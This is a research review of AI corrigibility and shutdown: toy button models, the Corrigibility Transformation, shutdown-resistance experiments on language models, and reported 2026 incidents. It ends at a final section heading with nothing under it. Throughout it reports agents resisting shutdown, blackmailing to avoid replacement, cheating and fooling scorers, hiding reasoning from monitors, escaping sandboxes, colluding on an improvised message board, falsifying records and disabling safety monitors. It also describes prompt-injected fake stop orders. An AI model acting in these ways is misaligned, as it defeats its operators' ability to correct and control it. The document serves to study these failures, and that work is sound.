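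A forum user replying to MIRI's account in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* gives a simple case. A courier is crossing London to Tower Bridge and earns £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Someone else has a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. When the button is pressed, his pay is adjusted for the difference in journey time from where he is, so that he expects to earn the same as before. If the bridge is 20 minutes away and the cathedral 30, he gets an extra £10.

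The courier has no reason to grab the button or stop anyone from pressing it. He also can't profit from having it pressed after bad news, which is how the 2015 agent rigged its coin toss. If a closed road puts the bridge an hour away, a press leaves him earning what a man an hour from the bridge would earn. He has a reason to keep listening for the signal, since his payment is calculated as if he walks to the new destination. The forum user thinks this fully solves the narrow problem of switching goals, and wonders why MIRI describes it as open.

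It does solve that narrow problem, as long as somebody can calculate the payment. But as the forum user also points out, the courier won't take even one extra minute to prepare for a change. Suppose the direct route to the bridge takes 20 minutes, and another takes 21 but passes close to the cathedral. If a press comes ten minutes into the walk, he will be 30 minutes from the cathedral on the direct route and 5 minutes from it on the other. With a 50% chance of a press, his journey averages 30 minutes by the direct route and 18 by the other. He still takes the direct route, because his pay makes up for any time that a press adds.

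*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, another forum post, suggests that such waste is hard to avoid. It proves that no agent can robustly and coherently satisfy both a weak form of indifference to an event such as shutdown and a condition for making sensible bets. The betting condition applies to choices between actions that leave the event equally likely. It covers the courier's choice of route, since a press is equally likely on either one. He takes the route that saves one minute if the button isn't pressed and loses 25 minutes if it is.

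The waste grows with repeated correction. An operator may accept a longer walk for a single redirection, but would want the courier to stay somewhere central when expecting to redirect him all day. Each new payment removes his reason to stay there.

The scheme also needs a good estimate of what the courier would have earned under his old goal. A map of London is enough to make that estimate, but nobody has anything equivalent for an agent with a half-learned goal.

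### A goal that accepts updates

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* gets the estimate from the agent itself. It takes almost any goal and builds a second goal from it, under which the agent does the same work but accepts changes that arrive through channels its developers have designated. The method has four steps:

1. Give the agent a free choice, with every action, between accepting and rejecting updates.
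2. Have the agent predict how well each action would serve the original goal if it rejected updates.
3. Reward the agent with that prediction as soon as it chooses the action, whether or not it actually rejects updates.
4. Add a small fixed bonus if it accepts them.

In symbols, the new reward for taking action *a* in situation *s* is

*R*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*, rejecting updates) + *δ* × [1 if the agent accepts updates, 0 if not],

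where *Q* is the predicted total under the original goal and *δ* is the bonus. The agent gives no weight to later rewards, so it has no reason to protect its goal for the future. Any foresight in its behaviour comes from the prediction.

Suppose a robot is crossing a room to reach a target. The direct route crosses a tile that sends a shutdown signal nine times in ten. The robot can first detour to a button that disables the signal. The target is worth 19 by the direct route and 16 with the detour, because of the delay. The bonus is 8.

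| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, reject shutdown | 19 | 19 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | 1.9 | 27 |
| Disable the signal first, reject shutdown | 16 | 16 |
| Disable the signal first, accept shutdown | 16 | 24 |

Under the new goal, the robot takes the direct route and accepts a shutdown if the signal comes.

The robot must be free to reject the signal. Otherwise, the original goal's best option would be to disable the signal, since 16 is more than 1.9, and a reward based on that goal would teach the robot to do so. If the robot can refuse, a detour to prevent the signal wastes time. The designers then only have to make refusing unattractive, which the bonus does, and don't have to list every way of blocking a signal. The method requires that blocking the signal leave the robot at least slightly worse off, because otherwise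 blocking would tie with leaving the signal alone.

*Corrigibility Transformation* claims to meet four of the requirements without an extension. One is the third requirement, not causing a press, which depends on when the robot receives the bonus. The robot receives it for being willing to accept an update, even if no update comes, so it gains nothing by provoking one. For the fifth requirement, the paper proves that, until the first update signal, the agent does as well on the original goal as an agent that pursued that goal directly.

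To cover successors, the paper adds the possibility that agents created by the first agent reject updates. It also adds a penalty for creating such agents, large enough to outweigh any gain. The proof assumes a known list of the actions that create them. The paper suggests that, in the short run, this list could consist of training a neural network on a goal that doesn't accept correction. That list would miss the construction agent's quicker software if the agent wrote it by hand.

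### What the experiments found

The first experiment put an agent in a small grid with two shutdown tiles, one belonging to the designated channel and one not. Each shut the agent down 90% of the time unless the agent had pressed a button to disable it. The intended behaviour was to disable only the undesignated tile and accept a shutdown from the other. These are the results over 64 training runs, when both tiles were active:

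| Training method | Accepted a designated shutdown | Disabled the designated tile |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 6% | 11% |
| Small extra reward for accepting | 6% | 11% |
| Large extra reward for accepting | 9% | 11% |
| No option to refuse | 0% | 63% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89% | 3% |

The transformed agents accepted nearly every shutdown signal they could have received. The agents that couldn't refuse a signal learned in training to disable it first, as the coffee robot does, although nobody intended this. When the designated tile was already off, the transformed agents reached the target in every run, so learning to accept shutdown had not made them worse at the task.

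The second experiment tested a change of goal. Agents collected ripe and unripe fruit, and picking supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update to a policy of picking only ripe fruit. When fruit was plentiful, agents with an ordinary reward accepted the update about 5% of the time, and transformed agents about 98%. Agents that couldn't reject updates learned to avoid triggering them, picking an average of 5.15 unsupervised unripe fruits and only 0.33 supervised ones, though the two kinds were equally common. Agents given a large reward for accepting updates did almost as well as transformed agents when fruit was plentiful, but when it was scarce they accepted only 74% of updates, compared with 95% for transformed agents.

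The third experiment used three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, on 64 programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating the tests. The prompt told them to cheat and said that a monitor would read their reasoning and stop their code from running if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of tasks. When the prompt gave them a transformed version of the goal, this fell to 1%, and the share of cheating attempts in which they tried to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated about 92% of the time, which is by design, since the method changes only how the agent responds to correction.

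The language-model result is weaker evidence than the grid results. The transformed goal told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, but not to actually disable it, so a model that left the monitor on was following an explicit instruction. The result doesn't show what a model would do after training on the transformed reward, which the paper leaves for future work.

The fall in the models' disguised reasoning fits Soares and colleagues' argument that an agent with nothing to lose from correction would have no reason to deceive its operators in order to avoid it. The fall may also reflect the instruction to reason as if nobody would be watching.

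### More than one correction

Neither grid experiment corrected an agent twice. In the fruit experiment, an accepted update replaced the agent with a separately trained policy. The agent could receive that policy's expected reward immediately, so the episode did not have to continue. The performance theorem also covers performance only up to the first update signal.

The definition covers later updates because it requires the agent to accept them in every situation. But an update replaces the whole goal, including the part that makes the agent accept updates. Operators who want to correct the agent again must therefore transform each new goal to include that part before they install it. If they forget, or install the new goal incorrectly, the agent may resist the next correction. Treating a long history as a series of one-step problems hides this risk, because each step starts with an agent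 whose response to correction is already fixed.

The transformed agent also plans as if it will keep its original goal, so, like the courier, it is reluctant to prepare. It would take the direct route to the bridge every time. The proof shows that no other corrigible goal performs better, but it measures performance by the original goal and assumes the agent keeps that goal through every update. An operator who expects to change the goal cares instead about how well the agent serves its later goals.

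Repeated correction also depends on transparency. *Corrigibility Transformation* relies on the original goal, the one developers want to be able to correct, to meet Carey and Everitt's other two conditions: keeping the operator informed and making shutdown harmless. A transformed bridge inspector would accept any update the engineers sent, but until then it would keep inventing reports because its original goal rewards them.

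Suppose the engineers review the inspector once a month and correct any fault they notice, and the inspector accepts every correction. If they have a 50% chance of noticing a fault at each review, it has about a 3% chance of lasting through five reviews. If the invented reports cut their chance of noticing to 5%, the fault has a 77% chance of lasting that long.

The button model was therefore a reasonable place to start on correction, but a worse one for transparency. Armstrong proposed compensating an agent for shutdown so that it gains nothing by resisting. Changing a goal once needed only a better version of this compensation, and accepting updates in general needed a cleverer use of the same idea. For transparency, Carey and Everitt had to add the operator's knowledge and interests to the model before they could define what was missing, and their only sound design requires developers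 to know what is good for her.

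## Do tests on real models bear out the button model?

The coffee robot jams its stop button because it can't deliver coffee once it is switched off. Researchers can now test this explanation on language models that work as agents. A program called a harness carries out each action the model writes, returns the result and prompts the model for the next action until the task is done. If the explanation is right, an agent should resist a shutdown that interrupts its task but accept one that comes afterwards, since it would have no objection to shutdown itself.

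### A maths test with a shutdown in the middle

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems. As Thorstad describes the study, each model fetched the next problem by running a command. Partway through, a message told it that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

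The researchers then told the models to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when the prompt added that the model should shut down even if this interfered with its current task. It fell to 2% when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Thorstad warns against reading much into one study of one harmless task. He adds that the resistance came largely from Grok 4, and that the other twelve models might even count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is fair for the runs with an instruction to allow shutdown, but without one, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4. A company deploying an agent would care more about how often it resists after sensible instructions. But the button model is about what a goal leads an agent to do when nobody has told it how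 to treat the button, so the rate without the instruction is the relevant one.

In *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) rebuilt the test at Google DeepMind to find out why models resist. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each version and counted a trial as compliant only if the model's next action was to run the command.

| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
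|---|---|
| No advance notice of a shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions mention a possible shutdown and ask the model to comply | 84% |
| Instructions put shutdown above everything else | 100% |
| As above, and a newer model will replace this one after it is wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the maths | 100% |

A 7% compliance rate does not imply 93% sabotage, because the test also fails a model that only tries to submit its answers early. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied every time in the three versions where Gemini did, over 500 runs each. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate is probably below about 0.3%.

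Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance better than an innate survival drive. This result fits the button model quite well, since the coffee robot has no survival drive either, though people often cite it against worries about shutdown. The models accepted shutdown once they had finished the maths and it no longer interfered with their task. When Gemini did not comply despite the advance notice, its written reasoning referred to finishing its main task or at least keeping its progress.

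The version with the replacement added a threat to instructions that already produced full compliance, so it shows only that the threat did not overturn a clear order. Thorstad takes it as a sign that models comply when they know the reason for a request, but the test can't show that, because there was no resistance for a reason to remove.

A Palisade researcher replied online that the team had never claimed a survival drive and also attributes the behaviour to something like a drive to complete tasks. The remaining dispute is about how easily instructions remove it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified wording in their own set-up and found that it worked less well than theirs. The Palisade researcher argued that somebody can always find a prompt that removes a given behaviour, but that it is harder to find one that produces a behaviour developers have trained against, yet the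 team had found resistance on about its second attempt.

### A conflict of goals or a confusing order

Ambiguous instructions and conflicting goals would both lead a model to resist shutdown in the middle of a task, but for different reasons. The coffee robot understands that its owner wants it to stop, so its resistance comes from a conflict of goals. In the maths test, the same people set the problems and announce the shutdown, so a model that only wants to do as they ask must guess which instruction they care about more.

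Gemini's reasoning suggests that it was often unsure how to interpret the shutdown message. When it had no advance notice, it wondered whether the message was part of the real challenge in 33% of the runs where it failed to comply. With advance notice, it failed much less often, but it wondered about this in 89% of the failures. In the discussion of the post, one of the investigators compares the model to an escape-room player who is about to take a key when a voice announces that this will end the game. Most players would assume the voice was part of the puzzle.

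Participants in the same discussion disagree about what would count as evidence. The investigator thinks the maths test shows only that a model will protect a task somebody has just given it, not that it has acquired a general tendency to preserve itself. A critic replies that theorists predicted this protection of the task at hand. An AI needs no lasting wish to survive if it can work out, for each new task, that shutdown would get in the way.

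The two sides agree about how the agent reasons but disagree about how well people can control that reasoning. If developers can set an agent's goal in each session and rank a rule above it in plain words, "shutdown comes first" is a workable safeguard. The critic expects each such rule to stop only the behaviour it names, leaving other behaviours that help with the task and that nobody thought to forbid. The maths tests partly support both sides. A sentence in the prompt removed nearly all the resistance, but two teams got different results from sentences with the same aim.

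One set of experiments fits the button model badly. In 2025, Anthropic reported simulations in which models from across the industry would blackmail a user to avoid a shutdown. A reader of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post pointed to a variant in which the model had no explicit goal and its planned replacement shared its priorities and performed better. A coffee robot would accept such a replacement, since the coffee would still arrive. Most models still resorted to blackmail. Some reasoned that they had served the company well, so removing them must be bad for it. Others doubted the description of the replacement, and some simply asserted that self-preservation mattered. Anthropic suspected a combination of causes. Frustrated goals don't seem to explain all of the blackmail, unless the models had goals that the scenario didn't mention.

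### Interrupting ordinary work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu, Thornley and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a much wider range of work. They took a recording of an agent partway through a task, inserted a shutdown request and observed what a model did next. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask the harness to check whether a trusted operator had signed the request. They ran 63,000 tests, covering seven models, fifty tasks from each of three sources, six wordings of the request and ten points of interruption per task.

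Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (problems from real software projects), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on SWE-chat (recorded sessions between developers and coding agents). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three settings. The highest rate was 11.7%, for the small open model Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2.

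These rates are far below Palisade's, but they don't show by themselves that models have improved, because the tests differed. Palisade built a direct conflict into a task with a clear end point, while Biyani and colleagues interrupted ordinary work and offered a labelled way to stop.

A separate model sorted the reasons that models gave for not stopping. The figures are percentages of the failures in each setting.

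| Reason given | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task comes first | 12.0 | 22.0 | 25.8 |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| The request looks suspicious | 7.8 | 38.6 | 20.7 |
| Agrees to stop, but selects "postpone" | 1.8 | 0.0 | 18.5 |
| Reads the request as a deadline | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| None | 52.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 |
| Other | 7.8 | 9.3 | 17.1 |

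In roughly a quarter to a third of the failures, the model gave one of the coffee robot's reasons, that the task comes first or that the work is nearly finished. These failures make up about 0.2% of all tests on SWE-bench Verified, 1% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 0.5% on SWE-chat. In one example, the model Kimi K3 confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine and then postponed it because it hadn't yet submitted a finished fix. Biyani and colleagues caution that a stated reason doesn't establish a motive, and on SWE-bench Verified the models gave no reason for most failures.

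The wording of the stop request is another rough check on the explanation. Only one of the six wordings made finishing pointless, by telling the agent that the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not use its changes. In the button model, *V* then falls to about *V*₀, and the agent has no reason to resist stopping. This wording produced the fewest failures in all three settings. On SWE-chat, the failure rate was 0.3%, against 2.7% for a plain request to stop. But an emergency halt from a human overseer, which leaves the value of the task unchanged, had a rate of 0.4% there, so a tone of authority may matter as much as the agent's goal.

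The evidence on timing is less clear. An agent near the end of its task is more likely to succeed, so a shutdown deprives it of more and it should resist more. On SWE-bench Verified, the failure rate rose from 0.3% early in the recordings to 1.2% at the end. On Terminal-Bench 2, it peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9%, partly because Qwen questioned the request less often at later points. On SWE-chat, it hardly changed.

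### Telling a real request from a false one

In the 2015 model, the agent's observation always reveals whether the programmers have pressed the button. A language model usually receives the shutdown command as a line of text, which anyone might have written. Attackers hide commands in files and web pages that agents read, a technique called prompt injection. An agent that obeys every line of text is an easy target. The signature check in ShutdownMod deals with this problem.

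Biyani and colleagues also ran their requests on two of the three sources without the check. Models failed to comply in 502 of 4,200 tests, or 12%, compared with about 2% when they could verify the request. In about three-quarters of these failures, the model carried on without postponing or refusing. In the runs with the check, each request also included a short reminder about it, so the check may not explain the whole difference.

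The researchers then hid a fake emergency stop order, written as if by a human overseer, in data that the agent reads during Terminal-Bench 2 tasks. In this test, the agent is wrong to stop.

| Model | Failed to obey a real request, with the check | Failed to obey a real request, without it | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
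| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Without a check, the models that obeyed real requests most readily also tended to stop for false ones, and the most suspicious models ignored both. The pattern is rough because each model received 32 false requests, all with the same wording. Still, ranking these models by obedience alone would put Gemini 3.1 Pro near the top, although a stranger who could get a sentence into its files could usually switch it off.

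Without a way to verify the shutdown request, Fable 5 appears to resist shutdown almost a quarter of the time. With one, its failure rate on the same tasks is 0.0%, which suggests that it mostly doubted who was asking. Doubt is a weaker excuse for Qwen. It gave most of the responses on Terminal-Bench 2 that called the request suspicious, and few of those responses used the available check. Verifying the request would settle an honest doubt, but an agent that would rather keep working has a reason not to verify. The results can't distinguish that motive from carelessness.

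On SWE-chat, 61% of the failures came even after the harness had confirmed the signature. These are the closest cases in the data to the coffee robot, because the agent had confirmation that the request was real. They make up under 1% of the SWE-chat tests, and some may come from models that agreed to stop but selected the wrong option.

Researchers don't always agree on which requests an agent should obey. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, proposes a standard line of text that a server can use to ask an agent to halt. In one experiment, the line appeared in the output of the agent's own commands during a routine server health check. OpenAI's older models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped in none of 20 runs and never mentioned the request. When the same text appeared in the conversation instead, they acknowledged it in all 20 runs but still finished the task.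 Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time in the same setup. Munirathinam counts it as a failure when an agent ignores a halt request in command output, while Biyani and colleagues count it as a failure when an agent obeys one in a query result, even though the two requests look much the same to an agent with no way to check them.

Munirathinam also tested a harness that ends the run itself as soon as it detects the halt line. It stopped all 120 runs across six models, while asking the models to stop worked 23% of the time on the same task. *The Law of Stop* (2026) makes the related legal and engineering point that a model's output can't resist anything by itself, and operators can halt the surrounding program by revoking a credential or cutting a connection. An agent that can influence neither its harness nor the people who control it is in the same position as MuZero, so the button problem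 doesn't arise.

A stop button outside the model still needs authentication. Munirathinam's harness would presumably end a run for anyone who could reproduce the halt line. Holtman's control centre sends signed messages that give an agent permission to continue. This would protect the agent from forged stops, but anyone able to block the messages could halt it.

### What went wrong in 2026

In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

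OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns behind the behaviour: cheating to earn reward, persisting at seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation, and adopting other agents' goals. Refusing to shut down isn't one of them. METR likewise describes agents that joined the attack while recognising that it was outside the scope of their tasks.

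The agents' persistence is the pattern closest to the button model. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up. Many already had the answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had found it, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer.

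The agents treated isolation from the internet as the coffee robot treats its button, as an obstacle to their goal. To that extent, the incident supports the reasoning behind the toy model. It also supports the view that this reasoning does not depend on a survival drive. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that the group recruited "sacrificial" agents that deliberately ended their own runs to learn how the scorer worked. Those agents accepted an early end when it served the collective project, as an agent does when *V*₀ is larger than *V*.

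However, the agents did not attack shutdown itself. Activity on the message board wound down after many runs ended on July 12, and METR doesn't know why so many ended at once. OpenAI began stopping the remaining runs on July 19. In its account, OpenAI does not mention any agent resisting, although by then some had administrator access to one of its research clusters.

The operators could have stopped the agents well before that but did not. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, and staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. A different team at OpenAI had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know what it meant. This is a failure of what Carey and Everitt call vigilance. The agents also researched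 ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people and were mostly trying to fool the scorer, but people would have been reading the same transcripts.

Request authentication also failed in the opposite direction, when an agent accepted an unauthorised instruction. The agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems, recognised that this was unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation. OpenAI is now training models to distrust unauthorised instructions, but this may have side effects. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports a later case in which an OpenAI agent wrote, but never ran, scripts to secretly copy outgoing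 email to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI suspects that training against prompt injection played a part.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work for very long periods. Its users told it to post its results only on the company's chat system, but the task instructions said to publish them on a public site. The model got around its restrictions and published them. OpenAI paused internal access to the model, built a monitor that can halt a session, and then restored limited access. It also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs. The button model doesn't account for forgetting, since an agent can break a forgotten instruction without any incentive to do so.

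The incidents closest to the button problem involve monitoring. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases that combine overreach with deception, none of which involved effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence. However, NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* reports that two OpenAI agents weakened safety monitoring during coding jobs in October 2026, and that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation. An agent that disables a monitor leaves the button working but makes a press less likely. It breaks the second requirement if it does so to avoid a press. If it does so by accident, through an overzealous reading of its instructions, it breaks none of the five requirements but still falls short of corrigibility in the wider sense.

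OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was among the most obedient models in ShutdownMod, but it also took part in the July incident, where Greenblatt estimates that it accounted for about 5% of the activity. The conditions were very different, because the July agents ran without the safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers. OpenAI found that its normal harness and system prompt could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Even so, a model's willingness to stop when asked is weak evidence of what it will do before anyone asks.

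### What compliance today can show

An agent interferes with its button when *p*(*V* − *V*₀) is greater than *c*, the utility it loses by interfering. Current agents may comply because they lose little by stopping, or because interference is too difficult for them. METR judges that keeping a rogue agent running against a determined effort to shut it down is well beyond the abilities METR has observed. For an agent without that ability, *c* is very large. A model with the same incentives as the coffee robot would therefore pass many of today's tests, and the results would not show what it would do once interference became easy.

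The tests also mostly begin when the shutdown request arrives, but in the 2015 model the difficult step comes before the request. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would score as fully compliant. The models they tested were also pursuing goals they had just been given. A badly wrong goal acquired in training might produce more resistance, which these tests would not reveal.

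A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to judge how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Transcripts based on the two benchmarks averaged about 0.95 and 0.98. Those based on SWE-chat, a set of recorded developer sessions, scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for transcripts from real use. The low failure rates on SWE-chat are therefore probably better evidence about everyday behaviour than the benchmark rates, though they come from only fifty sessions.

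The studies also disagree on what happens as models improve. In Palisade's test the most capable models resisted shutdown most, but in ShutdownMod the small open model Qwen resisted most and some of the most advanced models almost never did. Developers may have trained their newer models to accept shutdown in the meantime. If so, we can't tell from the results whether the models learned a general respect for correction or only to obey requests like those in training. Thornley raised the same doubt about penalising a robot for blocking people's way to a button.

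The studies can support narrower conclusions. An unfinished task is sometimes enough to make a model resist shutdown, so the coffee robot's problem can occur in real systems. Clear instructions and a way to verify requests remove most of the resistance in current models. *The Law of Stop* mentions a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios in which resisting shutdown was among the least frequent misaligned motives, at roughly 16%. That is well below the rates in scenarios designed to put models under pressure.

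Several proposals would bring the tests closer to the toy model. Biyani and colleagues suggest placing the shutdown mechanism inside the agent's working environment, where the agent could tamper with it before a request arrives, and testing models deliberately trained to have bad goals. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls for "stand-down drills", which check that an agent has lost its access and stopped acting, including when it works in a team. ShutdownMod can't check this because it records one agent's reply and blocks any further commands. Nobody has yet reported a test in which capable agents with flawed goals could easily interfere with the button and believed the setting was real. If such agents still left the button alone, that would be good evidence against the toy model's prediction.

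## Has the button drawn researchers away from the wider problem?

Most tests on real models measure whether an agent stops when told to, which is a small part of corrigibility as the 2015 paper defined it. The button gave researchers a small, clear problem, and perhaps they worked on it instead of manipulation, transparency and repeated correction. This historical claim is true only if researchers neglected the wider problem and the button was the reason.

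### How the definition changed

In 2015, Soares and colleagues called the button problem a "small subset of the greater corrigibility problem", but authors who later needed a formal definition mostly used only this subset. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* gives four of the five button requirements as corrigibility "as defined by Soares et al.", leaving out the requirement that the system otherwise do its job. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), a survey of ways advanced systems might reason badly, credits the 2015 paper with "five criteria for corrigibility", although it replaces shutdown with any corrective measure that a switch can trigger. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, quotes the wider definition, then turns immediately to shutdown as the particular case. It compares this to an employer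 being able to dismiss a worker who doesn't respond to criticism.

Nayebi likewise calls the five button requirements the definition of corrigibility. Thorstad makes the reverse mistake. He writes that the 2015 paper "originally framed the shutdown problem broadly", but the framing he gives is the four-part definition of corrigibility. He then leaves deception, repair and the preservation of safety measures outside his paper's scope. The remaining problem is close to Thornley's three conditions, which had already dropped successors.

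The table shows which parts of the original definition each work covers.

| Work | Name for the problem | Changes of goal | Deception in general | Repair | Successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues, definition | Corrigibility | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Soares and colleagues, button list | Shutdown problem | No | No | No | Yes |
| *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* | Corrigibility | No | No | No | Yes |
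| Holtman | Corrigibility | Yes | No | In part | Yes |
| Carey and Everitt | Shutdown instructability | No | In part | No | Yes |
| Thornley | Shutdown problem | No | No | No | No |
| Nayebi | Corrigibility | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Corrigibility Transformation* | Corrigibility | Yes | No | No | By an extension |
| Thorstad | Shutdown problem | No | No | No | No |

The definition of corrigibility didn't narrow steadily. Holtman and *Corrigibility Transformation* added goal changes back to it, and Nayebi added honesty back. The two narrowest versions come from philosophers who openly narrowed the problem to suit their arguments and didn't call the result corrigibility. Thorstad asks about catastrophes, so he can leave deception to others without denying that it matters. The papers that call a narrow list of requirements corrigibility are better evidence for the objection.

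### What the people involved say

Holtman says that when he wrote his 2019 paper, he assumed AI safety researchers who read "corrigibility" would think of the formal list in the 2015 paper. Late that year he found that people used the word in many different ways, and that the meanings were drifting further apart. He has since tried to avoid it in technical papers.

He gave this account in an exchange with a critic who had read the paper's abstract as a promise of corrigibility in the ordinary sense. The critic complained that Holtman wrote "corrigible" when he meant that an agent had a formal property that might match corrigible behaviour in some situations. Holtman agreed with this description and said that mathematical writing often uses a word in both its ordinary and its formal sense. So by 2019 at least one person writing proofs used "corrigible" to mean the properties on the button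 list, but the people who discussed the subject online did not.

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI says it somewhat wishes it hadn't framed the problem as a choice between carrying on and shutting down, because it sees the real subject as preference learning. It doesn't say that the framing took attention away from deception or transparency. The outsiders who misread the puzzle as a claim that AI is simple seem to have been put off the subject altogether, so their reaction isn't evidence that the button distracted people already working on the wider problem.

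The most direct testimony comes from Max Harms, a MIRI researcher whose *CAST* (2024) reviews the earlier literature at length and proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal. Harms considers the 2015 paper something of a misstep and the toy model a distraction, though he respects the paper, accepts that an agent failing any of the four parts isn't corrigible, and agrees that penalties for deception won't work. The toy model treats a utility function as a calculation that designers can open up and edit, which is unlike a trained neural network. Its two utility functions describe the state of the world, whereas Harms thinks corrigibility concerns the relationship between an agent and the people it answers to. He also suspects that researchers wrote formulas before anyone had a clear intuitive idea of corrigibility, and that this held the concept back.

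That last point is almost exactly the objection, but it is one person's guess about the field. He can speak with authority only about his own thinking, which he says the paper didn't help.

His work is also more favourable to the button than his verdict, because it led him from the button towards the wider problem. He started with the button when he tried to formalise his ideas. A fixed score for shutting down gave his imaginary AI the familiar reasons to prevent or provoke a press, and these remained when he replaced the button with a spoken command. He concluded that obeying the command is the easy part and that it is difficult to build an agent that wants its operators to be in control. He now regards manipulation as the hard part of corrigibility.

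### Work that continued on the wider problem

Some researchers took up the wider problem in the same year as the button paper. Yudkowsky had named a "hard problem of corrigibility", and by October 2015 Jessica Taylor had posted a first attempt at it. According to LessWrong's wiki page on corrigibility, the problem is to find a single way of reasoning that would produce all the right behaviour. The agent would treat itself as unfinished and possibly flawed, including in how it learns, and would let its programmers correct it even when the correction looked wrong to it.

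This asks for more than an agent that wants to know what its programmers think. Suppose the coffee robot predicts that its owner will change its goal to tea, so it makes the change itself and locks her out to save time. If its guess about her wishes is wrong, she can no longer correct it. The wiki page says that the agent shouldn't work out the best correction and carry it out on its own, or take the programmer apart to extract what she knows.

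In an influential 2017 essay, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described corrigibility as a broad basin, like a bowl in which a ball rolls back to the bottom if it starts anywhere near the middle. Suppose a robot tries to do what its owner would want it to do now. She would want it to be honest with her and accept repairs, so it does both. If it is slightly wrong about her wishes, it still helps her find the mistake, and the next version is better. Developers would therefore need to get the agent only roughly right at the start. The button model leaves out this tendency of corrigibility to sustain itself through many corrections.

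In June 2022 Yudkowsky invited forum users to list the principles they would build into a limited AI meant for emergencies. Jan Kulveit's answer, which another user expanded in 2023, does not include a stop button. He would reduce the AI's reasons to gather resources, for example by penalising it if its state reveals anything about the state of a distant asteroid, because that would mean its actions had had effects that far away. He would also penalise long reasoning and hide tripwires in the AI's surroundings. Other models would predict whether people would disapprove of its plans, and a separate program would translate its reasoning for human readers. One item, making the AI want not to exist in the future, resembles a shutdown-seeking agent. Most of the others concern influence, oversight and transparency.

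The wiki page also lists posts that forum users have filed under corrigibility. Of the first hundred, eleven mention shutdown or an off switch in their titles. This count is crude because some posts discuss the button under other titles. Forum posts also take less work than proofs, which limits the comparison with formal papers. Still, the count suggests that the button did not dominate informal discussion as it did the formal papers.

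### Corrigibility as the only goal

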